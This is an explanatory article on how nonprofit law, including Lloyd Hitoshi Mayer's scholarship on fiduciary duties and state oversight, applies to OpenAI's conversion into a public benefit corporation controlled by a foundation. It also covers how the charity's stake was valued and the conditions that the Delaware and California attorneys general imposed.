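# Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer on nonprofit law and OpenAI's restructuring

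## Mayer's work and OpenAI's nonprofit structure

Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer is a law professor at the University of Notre Dame who studies the governance and regulation of American charities. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, falls within his field because it began in 2015 as a charity and a charity still controls it. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business so that investors could hold ordinary shares in it. Whether a charity may do this, and on what terms, depends on rules that lawyers developed for hospitals and foundations long before anyone applied them to an AI developer.

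### Mayer's career and what he has written

After Yale Law School and a clerkship with a federal judge in Pennsylvania, Mayer joined the Washington law firm Caplin & Drysdale, where he worked mainly on tax issues for nonprofits, according to his Notre Dame Law School faculty profile, *Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer*. Nonprofit Quarterly's author's note, also titled *Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer*, places him in the firm's Exempt Organizations Group ("exempt" means free of federal income tax). He stayed almost a decade, according to the Association of American Law Schools. Notre Dame hired him in 2005 and made him a full professor in 2011.

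Much of Mayer's published work is about politics and religion, including churches that endorse candidates, charities that lobby, and groups that spend on elections without naming their donors. A smaller set of works is more relevant to OpenAI. *Taxing Social Enterprise* (2014), which he wrote with Joseph Ganahl, is about businesses that pursue a social aim alongside profit. *Fiduciary Principles in Charities and Other Nonprofits* (2019) covers directors' fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, which in a charity include fidelity to its purpose. *Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* (2023) covers how supervision is divided among the states, an issue for any charity that incorporates in one state and works from another.

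He also writes online for a professional audience. The Nonprofit Law Prof Blog started in December 2007 under the law professors David Brennen and Darryll Jones, and TaxProf Blog announced Mayer as one of the new blog's five contributing editors. Justia's *May 2024 Notre Dame Law School Top Blawgs* (2024) still listed him among thirteen editors. The blog was active in October 2026, but his role there since the 2024 listing is unconfirmed.

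No title on Mayer's publication list, which runs into 2026, names OpenAI, and the University of Notre Dame's collection of his press comments, *Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer*, has none about the company. The blog carried at least one post on OpenAI in 2026, but the copy on LexBlog, a site that republishes legal blogs, has no byline and only reproduces the abstract of someone else's paper. None of these lists is exhaustive, so Mayer may have commented elsewhere. His general scholarship is relevant to OpenAI's case, but he does not apply it to OpenAI in any of these sources.

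Ellen Aprill, Mayer's co-author on churches and on tax exemption, has written about OpenAI's structure with two other nonprofit specialists, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz. Much of what outsiders understand about the early arrangement comes from this small group of lawyers.

### A corporation without owners

An ordinary company's shareholders elect its directors and receive the money when it does well. A charitable nonprofit has no shareholders. A board runs it, and instead of serving owners, the directors must pursue its charitable purpose, the public aim that the founders wrote into its founding documents.

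The word "nonprofit" is slightly misleading, because a charity can make as much profit as it likes. It cannot distribute that profit to private individuals and must put any surplus back into its work, as Lawfare explains in an article on corporate forms for AI companies. A charity's directors cannot take a share of its earnings either, notes Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University.

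A charity's money, property and rights are its charitable assets, and they must stay devoted to its purpose, which makes a conversion hard. The founders of a start-up can choose to sell it or make something else, but the directors of a charity hold its assets for the public. Chan Loui describes the purpose as a binding commitment to the public that the law makes difficult to abandon. California's attorney general took the same position on OpenAI in a December 2024 letter, writing that its assets were irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose, as Khari Johnson reported for CalMatters.

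A charity can't raise capital by selling shares, so it has to rely on donations, loans and whatever it earns. Lawfare counts this as a big disadvantage for anyone developing AI. The usual solution is for the charity to own a business. One example is The Philadelphia Inquirer, which Ebrahim considers a better model than OpenAI's. The newspaper is a for-profit company that can take in investment, and a nonprofit, the Lenfest Institute, owns it. The business may make a profit, but the charity's stake in it and any income from that stake remain charitable assets.

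The Inquirer is also a public benefit corporation, or PBC, the form OpenAI's business has now taken. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' interests. Delaware's statute requires directors to balance these with the interests of people the company materially affects, but it doesn't specify how much each should count. As Ebrahim points out, the board decides that, and also what to report about the company's benefits and harms. A PBC therefore has more room than an ordinary company to give up profit for the public's sake, but unlike a charity, it has owners and can pay profits to them.

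*The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a paper by Andrew Muchin Goldblatt that the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog shared, attacks OpenAI's use of the public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware's legislators designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, and they gave its directors legal cover for putting that purpose ahead of profit. OpenAI started with a mission and added profit, so the same cover now protects directors who move away from the mission. Goldblatt also objects to exculpation, a Delaware rule that lets a corporation excuse its directors from paying damages for careless decisions. He argues that these decisions most need policing in a company that exists for a mission. The argument is persuasive about the PBC's directors, but it has less force against the nonprofit above them, which remains a charity with a charity's duties. The public's remaining protection depends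 heavily on what that nonprofit can still do.

### State charity law and federal tax exemption

Two separate bodies of law apply to a charity, and press coverage of OpenAI often runs them together.

State law governs a charity's purpose, its directors' duties and the use of its assets. The state's attorney general enforces these obligations for the public because a charity has no shareholders to do so. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries, according to the statement in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

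Under federal law, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) grants the tax exemption, sets its conditions, and can revoke it. Mayer's comments to reporters cover both federal tax law and state enforcement. He has explained that a charity may not endorse a political candidate and that the federal penalty is loss of tax-exempt status. On state enforcement, he has talked about attorneys general when discussing lawsuits against GoFundMe and PayPal over misleading donation pages, and he recalled a similar suit against PayPal in 2017.

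Losing its tax exemption would cost a charity a great deal, but state law would still require it to use its assets for its charitable purpose. State law is therefore the harder constraint on a conversion like OpenAI's. Tax rules matter when a charity goes into business with for-profit partners, because the IRS looks at whether the charity has kept control of the venture. Benjamin Leff discusses this issue in an essay on Elon Musk's 2024 suit against OpenAI. A nonprofit that lets its investors take control risks losing its exemption and getting into a dispute with the attorney general.

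The distinction also helps interpret a change Ebrahim noticed in how OpenAI describes its mission on the public form that charities file with the IRS each year. On its form for 2022, OpenAI wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity", but it dropped the word "safely" from the form for 2024, filed in late 2025. Ebrahim takes this as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. It may be, but the form is not the charity's founding document, and changing its wording does not by itself change what the directors must legally pursue.

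### OpenAI's structure, 2015 to 2025

In 2015, OpenAI's founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware as a nonprofit. In their launch post, quoted in Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*, they promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The certificate of incorporation, as quoted in Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz's *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, committed the corporation to research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public", and to seeking to open-source it "when applicable". That wording does not include the now familiar mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

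In 2019, OpenAI's board set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, because the organization had raised only about $130 million of the $1 billion it needed in donations, according to the Daily Journal. Employees and outside investors could hold interests in the subsidiary, but it remained subordinate to the charity.

OpenAI's structure included a cap on investors' profit. Ebrahim gives Microsoft's limit as 100 times its initial investment, so its first $1 billion could return at most $100 billion. Anything over the caps was to go to the nonprofit. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable businesses in history, but the founders said they were planning for that case.

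The other was control, which the limited partnership gave to the nonprofit. In such a partnership, the limited partners put in money and have little say, while a general partner manages everything. OpenAI LP's general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a small company that the nonprofit owned and controlled. OpenAI GP LLC also managed the other for-profit entity, in which Microsoft held its interest. The nonprofit's board therefore ran the whole group, and Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz conclude that the charitable purposes were meant to guide all of it. Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion by 2024 but had no seat on that board. Outside lawyers began to watch the arrangement closely in November 2023, when, as Fortune (2024) recounts, the board ousted and then rehired the chief executive, Sam Altman.

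By December 2024, OpenAI's investors wanted a more conventional structure. They had put in $6.6 billion that autumn on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a business with ordinary shares and no profit caps. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* reports that the company published its plan on December 27, under the title "Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission". The for-profit arm would become a Delaware public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, founded to develop AI for the public, would give up control of the for-profit and concentrate on making grants, with tens of billions of dollars to spend. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) objected that this inverted the structure, since a charity may abandon its purposes only under specific conditions,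 which were probably absent here.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, following talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI (2025) repeated the commitment ten days later in a letter to California's attorney general. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported the announcement as a reversal in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. It did reverse OpenAI's position on control, but the company kept the rest of its December plan, under which the business would become a PBC.

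In October 2025, the two attorneys general accepted a deal, and OpenAI carried out what it calls its recapitalization, exchanging the old interests in the business for shares in a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation's stake had made it the largest charity in the United States by December 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

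The Foundation's 26% stake is a claim on the company's value and is separate from its control of the company. Nonprofit control, in the legal sense, is the power to choose and remove the directors of the business. The Foundation holds that power through a special class of stock, the Class N shares, and would keep it even if it sold the whole 26%, as Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Ebrahim is therefore mistaken, or at least imprecise, when he infers from the 26% that the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control. He himself notes that the Foundation's board appoints every director of the PBC.

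The nonprofit's role is still weaker than it was in 2019, and Not For Private Gain, a coalition of the restructuring's critics, describes the change more exactly. Under the partnership, the nonprofit managed the business. Now it picks the managers, who no longer have to put the charitable mission ahead of profit, except in safety and security decisions.

### What someone judging the conversion has to settle

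OpenAI's nonprofit gave up the partnership for a 26% stake and a special class of shares. Judging whether this was a breach or a fair exchange requires first establishing what the charity's purpose was and how tightly it bound the directors and the assets. Mayer's 2019 work on fiduciary principles is relevant to that question.

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and both states' attorneys general took part in the 2025 negotiations. Their powers may differ, and a charity with ties to two states might find one regulator easier to satisfy than the other. Mayer's 2023 article covers which state can act in such cases.

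The last issue is who can sue. An attorney general may decide to settle or do nothing, and a charity has no shareholders who could sue instead. Musk sued as a co-founder, but a judge dismissed his case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late, PBS reported. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and it is not obvious who else could bring that question to court.

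## What OpenAI's directors and assets were bound to do

### Care, loyalty and fidelity to purpose

A charity's directors owe it duties of care and loyalty. Care means paying proper attention, such as by reading the papers, asking questions and taking advice before a big decision. Loyalty means putting the charity's interests ahead of their own. Mayer's 2019 chapter, *Fiduciary Principles in Charities and Other Nonprofits*, surveys both duties, drawing on state law, federal tax rules and model statutes. It covers the duty of obedience, which means fidelity to the charity's purpose, in a separate part on other legal obligations, along with disclosure and record-keeping. Some scholars instead rank obedience alongside care and loyalty, as a third duty that company directors don't have.

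A director's liability can depend on whether fidelity to purpose is part of the duty of loyalty. Delaware's exculpation rule covers carelessness but not disloyalty. If loyalty includes fidelity to purpose, the rule doesn't protect a director who knowingly takes a charity away from its purpose, even if the director doesn't profit. Ellen Aprill and Jill Horwitz define loyalty this way in a 2025 article. Under their definition, directors must act in what they reasonably believe to be the charity's best interests "in light of its purposes". Mayer shared the article's abstract without comment on the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog. According to the abstract, directors can be confused about their responsibilities when entities intersect. The abstract doesn't mention OpenAI, but anyone who sits on the boards of both OpenAI's charity and its business faces this problem.

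Mayer's chapter also covers remedies, including those available to attorneys general and other parties. In practice, attorneys general do most of the enforcing, which is difficult because the United States had almost a million public charities by 2010. Courts make enforcement harder by deferring to directors. As Mead and Pollack explain in a law review article on nonprofit directors' duties, judges generally apply corporate law to nonprofits because nonprofit and for-profit corporations have a common origin. Corporate law includes the business judgment rule, under which a court won't second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Shareholders who dislike such a decision can sell their shares or vote the directors out, but nobody can do either at a charity, so the same deference gives its directors much more freedom.

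### Charities that run businesses

A charity may support itself by selling goods or services, as many hospitals do. In *The “Independent” Sector*, Mayer (2012) examines these fee-for-service charities and treats public benefit as the key requirement for charities' legal advantages. By that standard, OpenAI can sell subscriptions as long as the sales still serve its charitable purpose.

Mayer returned to the subject in a 2022 chapter, *Searching for the Optimal Legal Limits on Charity Entrepreneurship*, which looks at ventures that try to both do good and make money. Its publisher's summary mentions Kickstarter, whose founders gave up the chance to go public and made a legal commitment to goals other than maximizing profit. OpenAI, by contrast, began with such a commitment and had filed confidentially for a public offering by June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential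 IPO*. The comparison is not Mayer's, but it shows why rules for founders who volunteer a public purpose, and can choose how much profit to give up, may not suit directors who are already bound by one. OpenAI's directors had to justify every concession to investors by what it did for the charity.

### The board's reversal in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. Four days later, after negotiations, both men returned and several directors resigned.

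The board had the legal power to do this because it controlled the whole group. The directors owed their duty of loyalty to the charity and its purpose, so that duty did not require them to protect Microsoft's money.

The board had less power in practice than in law. Most of the employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and Altman asked in exchange for an entirely new nonprofit board, according to *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of the University of Chicago podcast Capitalisn't, which calls the old board "toothless". Elon Musk instead blames Microsoft. In his lawsuit, as ProMarket summarizes it, he says Microsoft's pressure reversed a "Board coup" and destroyed the checks and balances that protected the mission. Musk was suing OpenAI and owned a competitor, so his account needs some discounting, but it is compatible with the podcast's. Microsoft had invested $10 billion within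 a few months of ChatGPT's release, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. A charitable purpose binds directors and assets, but it does not stop engineers from resigning or make an investor put in more money, and an AI company isn't worth much without engineers or investment.

The directors probably did not breach their duties by reinstating Altman. They could reasonably have thought that the charity would do less for its purpose with no laboratory staff than with Altman in charge. They could also have let the company collapse, since the purpose is about what AI does for humanity and does not mention OpenAI's survival. The business judgment rule would probably have protected either choice. Whether they met their duty of care when they dismissed him is a harder question, because a careful board would have worked out beforehand how the staff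 and Microsoft were likely to react. Mayer does not appear to have written about the episode, so this analysis applies the general law and does not report his views.

The aftermath mattered more for the conversion than the four days themselves, because a new board, formed under pressure from people with a stake in the business, later announced the plan to turn OpenAI's business into a PBC.

### Reading the purpose clause

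Any test of a charity's conversion has to start with its founding document. OpenAI's seems to have had two versions of its purpose clause. The 2015 certificate described technology for the public's benefit, open-sourced "when applicable". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by critics, quoted the articles of incorporation as giving a different purpose, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI must therefore have amended the clause between 2015 and 2025.

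The later wording describes an outcome. The signatories of the open letter, who included former OpenAI employees, conclude from this that "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission." On this reading, the directors may build AGI, fund safety research, or hold a product back, depending on which does most for humanity, and commercial success counts only as far as it helps humanity. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, takes a friendlier view of commerce in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), describing the business as one of the ways OpenAI advances the mission.

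The text is weak because it allows both readings. Under the old clause, a court could at least ask whether OpenAI had open-sourced something and whether doing so was "applicable". It would be much harder for a court to find that a particular product launch had failed to benefit all of humanity. The amended clause probably gives the directors more room than the old one, even though it sounds grander.

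Understanding AI asks whether anyone can enforce the promises in the founders' 2015 launch post. A blog post cannot define the charitable purpose by itself because it is not a founding document, but it might help a court interpret an ambiguous clause in one.

### Whether the purpose could be changed

Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz take the strict view in their Bloomberg Law article against the December 2024 plan, arguing that only extraordinary circumstances justify abandoning a charitable purpose. Their standard resembles cy pres, a doctrine from charitable trust law that lets a court redirect a gift to a similar purpose when the original has become impossible or impractical. A trust to cure a disease that no longer exists would qualify. OpenAI's purpose was far from impossible or impractical in 2025, when AGI had not arrived and the question of who would benefit from it had become more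 pressing.

Other lawyers think a charity that is a corporation has more freedom than a charitable trust. In a law review article, Katz cites an early draft of principles for nonprofits from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law influence American courts. Under that draft, a charitable corporation "may change its purpose to another charitable purpose" simply by amending its articles. It could then spend its existing assets on either the old purpose or the new one, unless a donor had attached conditions to a gift. In a 2019 chapter, Mayer critiques the institute's later draft restatement of the law of charitable nonprofits.

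Whether the directors could have carried out the December 2024 plan to make the nonprofit a grant-maker depends on which rule applies. The permissive rule would have let them amend the certificate and go ahead, because making grants for health or science is also charitable. The strict rule would have prevented this. It might also mean that assets OpenAI acquired under the 2015 wording are still subject to that wording, despite the earlier amendment. Even the permissive draft requires the new purpose to be charitable, so no amendment could have released the assets to investors for less than they were worth.

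In May 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. It therefore no longer needed permission to abandon its purpose, and its lawyers could defend the revised plan as faithful to that purpose. They did so that month in a letter to California's attorney general, and also attacked the plan's critics, according to Obsolete, a newsletter that obtained the letter. Obsolete's article *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* acknowledges that the nonprofit would be able to fire the directors of the new public benefit corporation. It objects that the nonprofit would lose direct ownership and day-to-day control, and that a duty to put the mission first might become a duty to balance it against profit. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the restructuring, made a similar objection in *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. He said the new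 company's directors would not have to pursue the existing purpose.

The critics had the stronger argument, because keeping a purpose in the charity's certificate is worth less if the people who run the business can weigh it against other things. California's later agreement with OpenAI answers part of the objection by requiring the nonprofit's board to make the charity carry out its purpose. But the board must still do this indirectly, through directors it appoints.

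### Control as a charitable asset

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit had two valuable assets, a claim on profits above the investors' caps and control of the business. Control can be worth money even to an owner who never collects a dividend, because the owner decides what the company builds, whom it sells to and whether it is sold. Directors who gave up control for nothing would be giving away charitable assets.

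OpenAI's nonprofit no longer manages the business, but its Class N shares let it choose the PBC's directors and veto several decisions. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend the article that states its mission, change its governance guidelines, sell the company or a material part of its assets, or issue more Class N shares.

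Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) describes a gap between choosing directors and controlling them. The company pays its directors, whoever nominated them, and they have a financial reason to maximize profit. The nonprofit can dismiss them, but that power may not be enough to control the company, since the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned as CEO within days.

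### Pricing the stake

A charity that gives up an asset must get fair value for it, normally the price an informed and willing buyer would pay an informed and willing seller. When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, Taylor put the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the company was worth about $500 billion ($130 billion ÷ 0.26). Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* puts Microsoft's 27% stake at $135 billion, which implies the same total.

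Eight months earlier, in February 2025, Musk had made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit arm. The Foundation's shares were worth a third more than that in October, but OpenAI's valuation had also risen, so the increase does not by itself show that the board was right not to sell. Capitalisn't subtitled its episode that spring "OpenAI's $300 Billion Question". At that valuation, Musk's offer was equal to about 32% of the company, more than the 26% that the Foundation ended up with.

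Neither figure gives a price for control. Musk offered a single sum for the nonprofit's profit rights and its control, without saying how much was for each. He was also suing OpenAI and competing with it, so he may have been willing to pay extra to obstruct a rival, or may not have expected anyone to accept. The $130 billion covers only the shares. It leaves out both the control the Foundation kept and the management rights it lost. To price those rights, an appraiser would have to value the company twice, with and without them.

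The strongest criticism of the price concerns the nonprofit's share of OpenAI's profits. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his conclusion that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, which would have been worth at least $250 billion at the October price.

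Whether he is right depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose it eventually pays out $5 trillion. With an undiluted 26%, the Foundation would get $1.3 trillion. Under the old terms it would have received everything above the investors' caps, so the old terms would have been better unless those caps totaled more than $3.7 trillion. If OpenAI pays out only $500 billion, the break-even point falls to $370 billion, and the new terms look much safer. The nonprofit swapped a large claim on an extreme success for a smaller claim on any success, and it got something it could use sooner. Taylor makes this last point when he says the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". The swap could be sensible for an ordinary investor, but it is odder for a charity whose founders designed the caps for the extreme case.

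The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying the Foundation gets "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That would take growth of about 16.6% a year, and if the company issued no new shares, it would then be worth over $5 trillion. The warrant gives back some of the Foundation's claim on extreme success, but OpenAI did not say how many shares "significant" meant, and Mowshowitz objected that nobody could value the warrant.

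At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in further shares, according to a New York Times report, relayed by Slashdot, on its first tax filing since the deal. Those rights are presumably the warrant, and the 26% does not include them. If the equity was still 26% of the company, the company was worth about $539 billion, and the equity and rights together came to 31% of that. This is more than the headline 26%, but still far short of the half that Mowshowitz thought fair. By June 2026 OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, which would make an undiluted 26% worth about $222 billion. The rise has made the Foundation richer, but the directors had a duty to get fair value at the time of the exchange, and the later price cannot show whether they did.

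### Directors on both sides of the deal

It is easier to trust that a price is fair when the people who agree to it have nothing to gain from the other side. If most of a board has a conflict, a Delaware court can set aside the business judgment rule and make the directors prove that the price and the process were fair. According to Transformer, Altman took no equity in the new company, which removes the most obvious conflict, but directors who serve both organizations still have divided loyalties.

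In October 2026, a year after the deal, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' assessment. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had joined that September. Because of this overlap, mostly the same people will be deciding for both the Foundation and the company when the two disagree in future about a safety delay or the sale of shares. The overlap in 2026 doesn't prove that a conflict of interest affected the price in 2025.

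Chan Loui and Horwitz had asked for the nonprofit to become independent of OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that agreements in earlier conversions deliberately avoided shared leadership and financial dependence. Taylor defends the connection as useful because the charity gains when the company succeeds. The Foundation does have more money when the company does well, but it is less clear that this serves its purpose, which may sometimes require the company to earn less.

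The duty of care also applies to financial dependence. Mayer's chapter discusses managing charitable funds under that duty, and prudent managers normally spread their investments. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $167 billion tied to one company. A coalition called Eyes on OpenAI wants it to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. The Foundation can't answer that it needs its other shares to keep control of the business, as a charity usually might, because its Class N shares secure that control on their own.

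## Which attorney general can act, and what OpenAI had to accept

### Mayer's defense of attorneys general

In *Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* (2023), Mayer mostly defends the existing role of state attorneys general in regulating charities against complaints that they play politics with their powers and use them too rarely. He argues that reformers overlook the advantages of having a political official in the role, as well as the restraints that courts and tight budgets already impose. He admits that oversight is light, but says reformers lack the data to support their assumption that charities are hiding a lot of misconduct, so he sees no case for heavy new burdens on every charity.

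Mayer supports some modest reforms. Attorneys general would need a state court's approval for every settlement they negotiate, and a few more people, such as a charity's current directors and its substantial donors, could sue in limited circumstances.

Mayer's essay is general, and only some of it fits OpenAI. His point about hidden misconduct matters little here because OpenAI published its plan on its website, so the attorneys general needed lawyers and bankers rather than tip-offs. His reliance on the courts fits even less well. No judge had to approve the October 2025 deal, so one of the restraints he describes was missing. His proposed reform would have supplied that restraint if a state's promise not to object to a transaction counts as a settlement, and a judge could then have asked to see the valuation.

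The deal also has a political side. The first condition in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is that the company keep its headquarters in California, and the preamble discusses jobs and tax revenue at length. OpenAI's mission concerns all of humanity, so the location of its headquarters has little to do with it. But the condition is harmless, and having such a large employer in the state gives an attorney general a reason to keep paying attention.

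### Two states, one charity

Mayer's essay is about sharing authority within a state among attorneys general, judges, legislators and private parties. Its abstract does not address a charity with ties to two states, so other law has to determine which attorney general can act in OpenAI's case.

Delaware's attorney general has a claim to authority because OpenAI is incorporated there. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a corporation was formed governs the dealings between the corporation and its directors. A California statute puts that state's attorney general in charge of supervising charities. It covers "foreign" charities, meaning ones incorporated elsewhere, if they do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI does both.

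Critics had argued to California that the internal affairs doctrine did not apply. OpenAI addressed the issue only in a footnote in its May 2025 letter, and the October agreement avoids it through a compromise. Delaware law governs the directors' duties, but OpenAI accepts that it holds charitable assets in California and that a San Francisco court will hear any dispute. A California judge could therefore decide what Delaware law requires of OpenAI's directors. The choice of state may not matter much for interpreting the mission. According to Lawfare, courts in both states can look beyond the articles of incorporation to other evidence of a company's purpose, such as a 2019 podcast in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the "goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

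So both attorneys general could act, and OpenAI could not escape the stricter one by satisfying the other. In a 2016 essay, Mayer considered a different division of oversight, between the states and the federal government. He concluded that with better coordination and a national source of funding, it would probably work at least as well as a single regulator. In *The Rising of the States in Nonprofit Oversight*, Mayer (2016) was also optimistic about the states because he saw them organizing among themselves. Delaware and California did coordinate on OpenAI, but the case was so conspicuous that it is weak evidence of how the states handle an ordinary charity.

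State attorneys general have very few people overseeing charities. According to the blog Nonprofit Imperative (2016), 48 jurisdictions together had about 355 lawyers and other staff doing this work. Nearly a third of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time employee, and only 19% had ten or more. With about a million public charities in the country, that is roughly one regulator for every 2,800. To remedy this, Mayer and Brendan Wilson proposed in an earlier article state agencies that would work with the attorneys general but have some independence from them, funded by the federal tax on private foundations' investment income.

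Scholars returned to the subject in 15 articles and commentaries from a 2024 symposium at the Urban Institute, a Washington research organization. *The Future of Nonprofit Regulation* (2026), from the Center on Nonprofits, Philanthropy, and Social Enterprise, announces them and quotes an editor who says the Trump administration's sudden regulatory changes have made the topic more timely. Mayer advises the Urban Institute's Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project. If federal oversight becomes less dependable, those small state offices will have to do more of the oversight.

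### The two reviews

When a nonprofit hospital is sold, attorneys general routinely make sure the proceeds continue to serve the community. Their national association counts healthcare conversions as one of the five main areas of their charity work (NAAG, 2021). There is no such category for AI developers, so both offices had to rely on their general powers over nonprofit corporations and charitable trusts.

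Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. Her office hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company as its financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The review looked at whether the mission would come ahead of profit, whether the nonprofit would keep control, and whether it would be treated fairly in both money and access to OpenAI's technology. Hiring a separate adviser was sensible because OpenAI's bankers were hardly neutral. But the announcement gives none of Moelis's figures, so outsiders can't check them.

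California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating OpenAI by December 6, 2024. That day a deputy, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to OpenAI to ask about its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and how it planned to transfer them out of the nonprofit, Johnson reported. In a petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website, critics asked Bonta to sue, halt the restructuring and see that the assets went to independent nonprofits.

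Under the agreement, Bonta's decision not to object rests "solely" on information and promises that OpenAI supplied, including its assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Bonta did not vouch for the price, but if OpenAI left out a material fact, California's promise not to object no longer holds.

Both offices also used charity law to press OpenAI about its products, which they could not have done with an ordinary software company. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reports that in September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this.

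Mayer does not appear to have commented on either review.

### What the May 2025 reversal left open

Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for OpenAI's announcement in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The December plan would have ended that control and, as Bloomberg Law pointed out, would also have relieved the operating business of its duty to advance the nonprofit's purposes. In May, OpenAI still planned to turn that business into a PBC.

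The May announcement also did not define "control." OpenAI had published so few details that Not For Private Gain (2025) had to assess the new plan by Delaware's default rules. Under those rules, shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, so a nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares could not elect a board on its own. OpenAI had not yet explained which shares would carry votes, whether the nonprofit could dismiss directors as well as choose them, or who would oversee safety.

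Even if a nonprofit picks every director of a PBC, those directors have different duties from the nonprofit's own. Suppose a chatbot feature would earn a lot of money but do the public slightly more harm than good. A charity's director may vote for it only if it would advance the charity's purpose overall, perhaps because the revenue would pay for something more useful. A PBC's director may weigh the harm and still vote for the feature because shareholders would gain. If that director weighs the harm badly, it is mainly up to the shareholders, who benefited from the decision, to complain. According to a summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, no Delaware PBC had been held liable for neglecting its public mission.

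### The October 2025 conditions

The nonprofit's board has the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but neither state's text calls that power sole, so other shareholders may be able to remove directors too, though they could not choose the replacements. The PBC needs the nonprofit's approval to create any new shares that vote on directors, so it can't get around the rule by issuing such shares on its own. A larger gap is that these powers last only as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N shares, which its own board may decide to give up.

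The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit, and on safety and security issues its directors may consider only that mission, not the shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This is the strongest condition in the deal because, for those decisions, it removes the balancing of interests that makes a PBC director's duty so loose. Its effect depends on what counts as a safety issue, which neither state defined. Halting the release of a dangerous model clearly qualifies. A military contract or a cut to the testing budget might, and the PBC's directors will often be the first to decide whether it does.

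The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and can order precautions, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The PBC must also sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety-related actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and see the same information as its directors. The nonprofit can change the committee's authority if it notifies California in advance.

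California gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a headquarters move out of the state. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete. Delaware gets the same notice of all of these except a headquarters move, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The notice does not come with a veto, so an attorney general who disliked a change might have three weeks to get to court. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review these transactions, but the agreement does not fund everyday monitoring, so Mayer and Wilson's complaint about money applies there.

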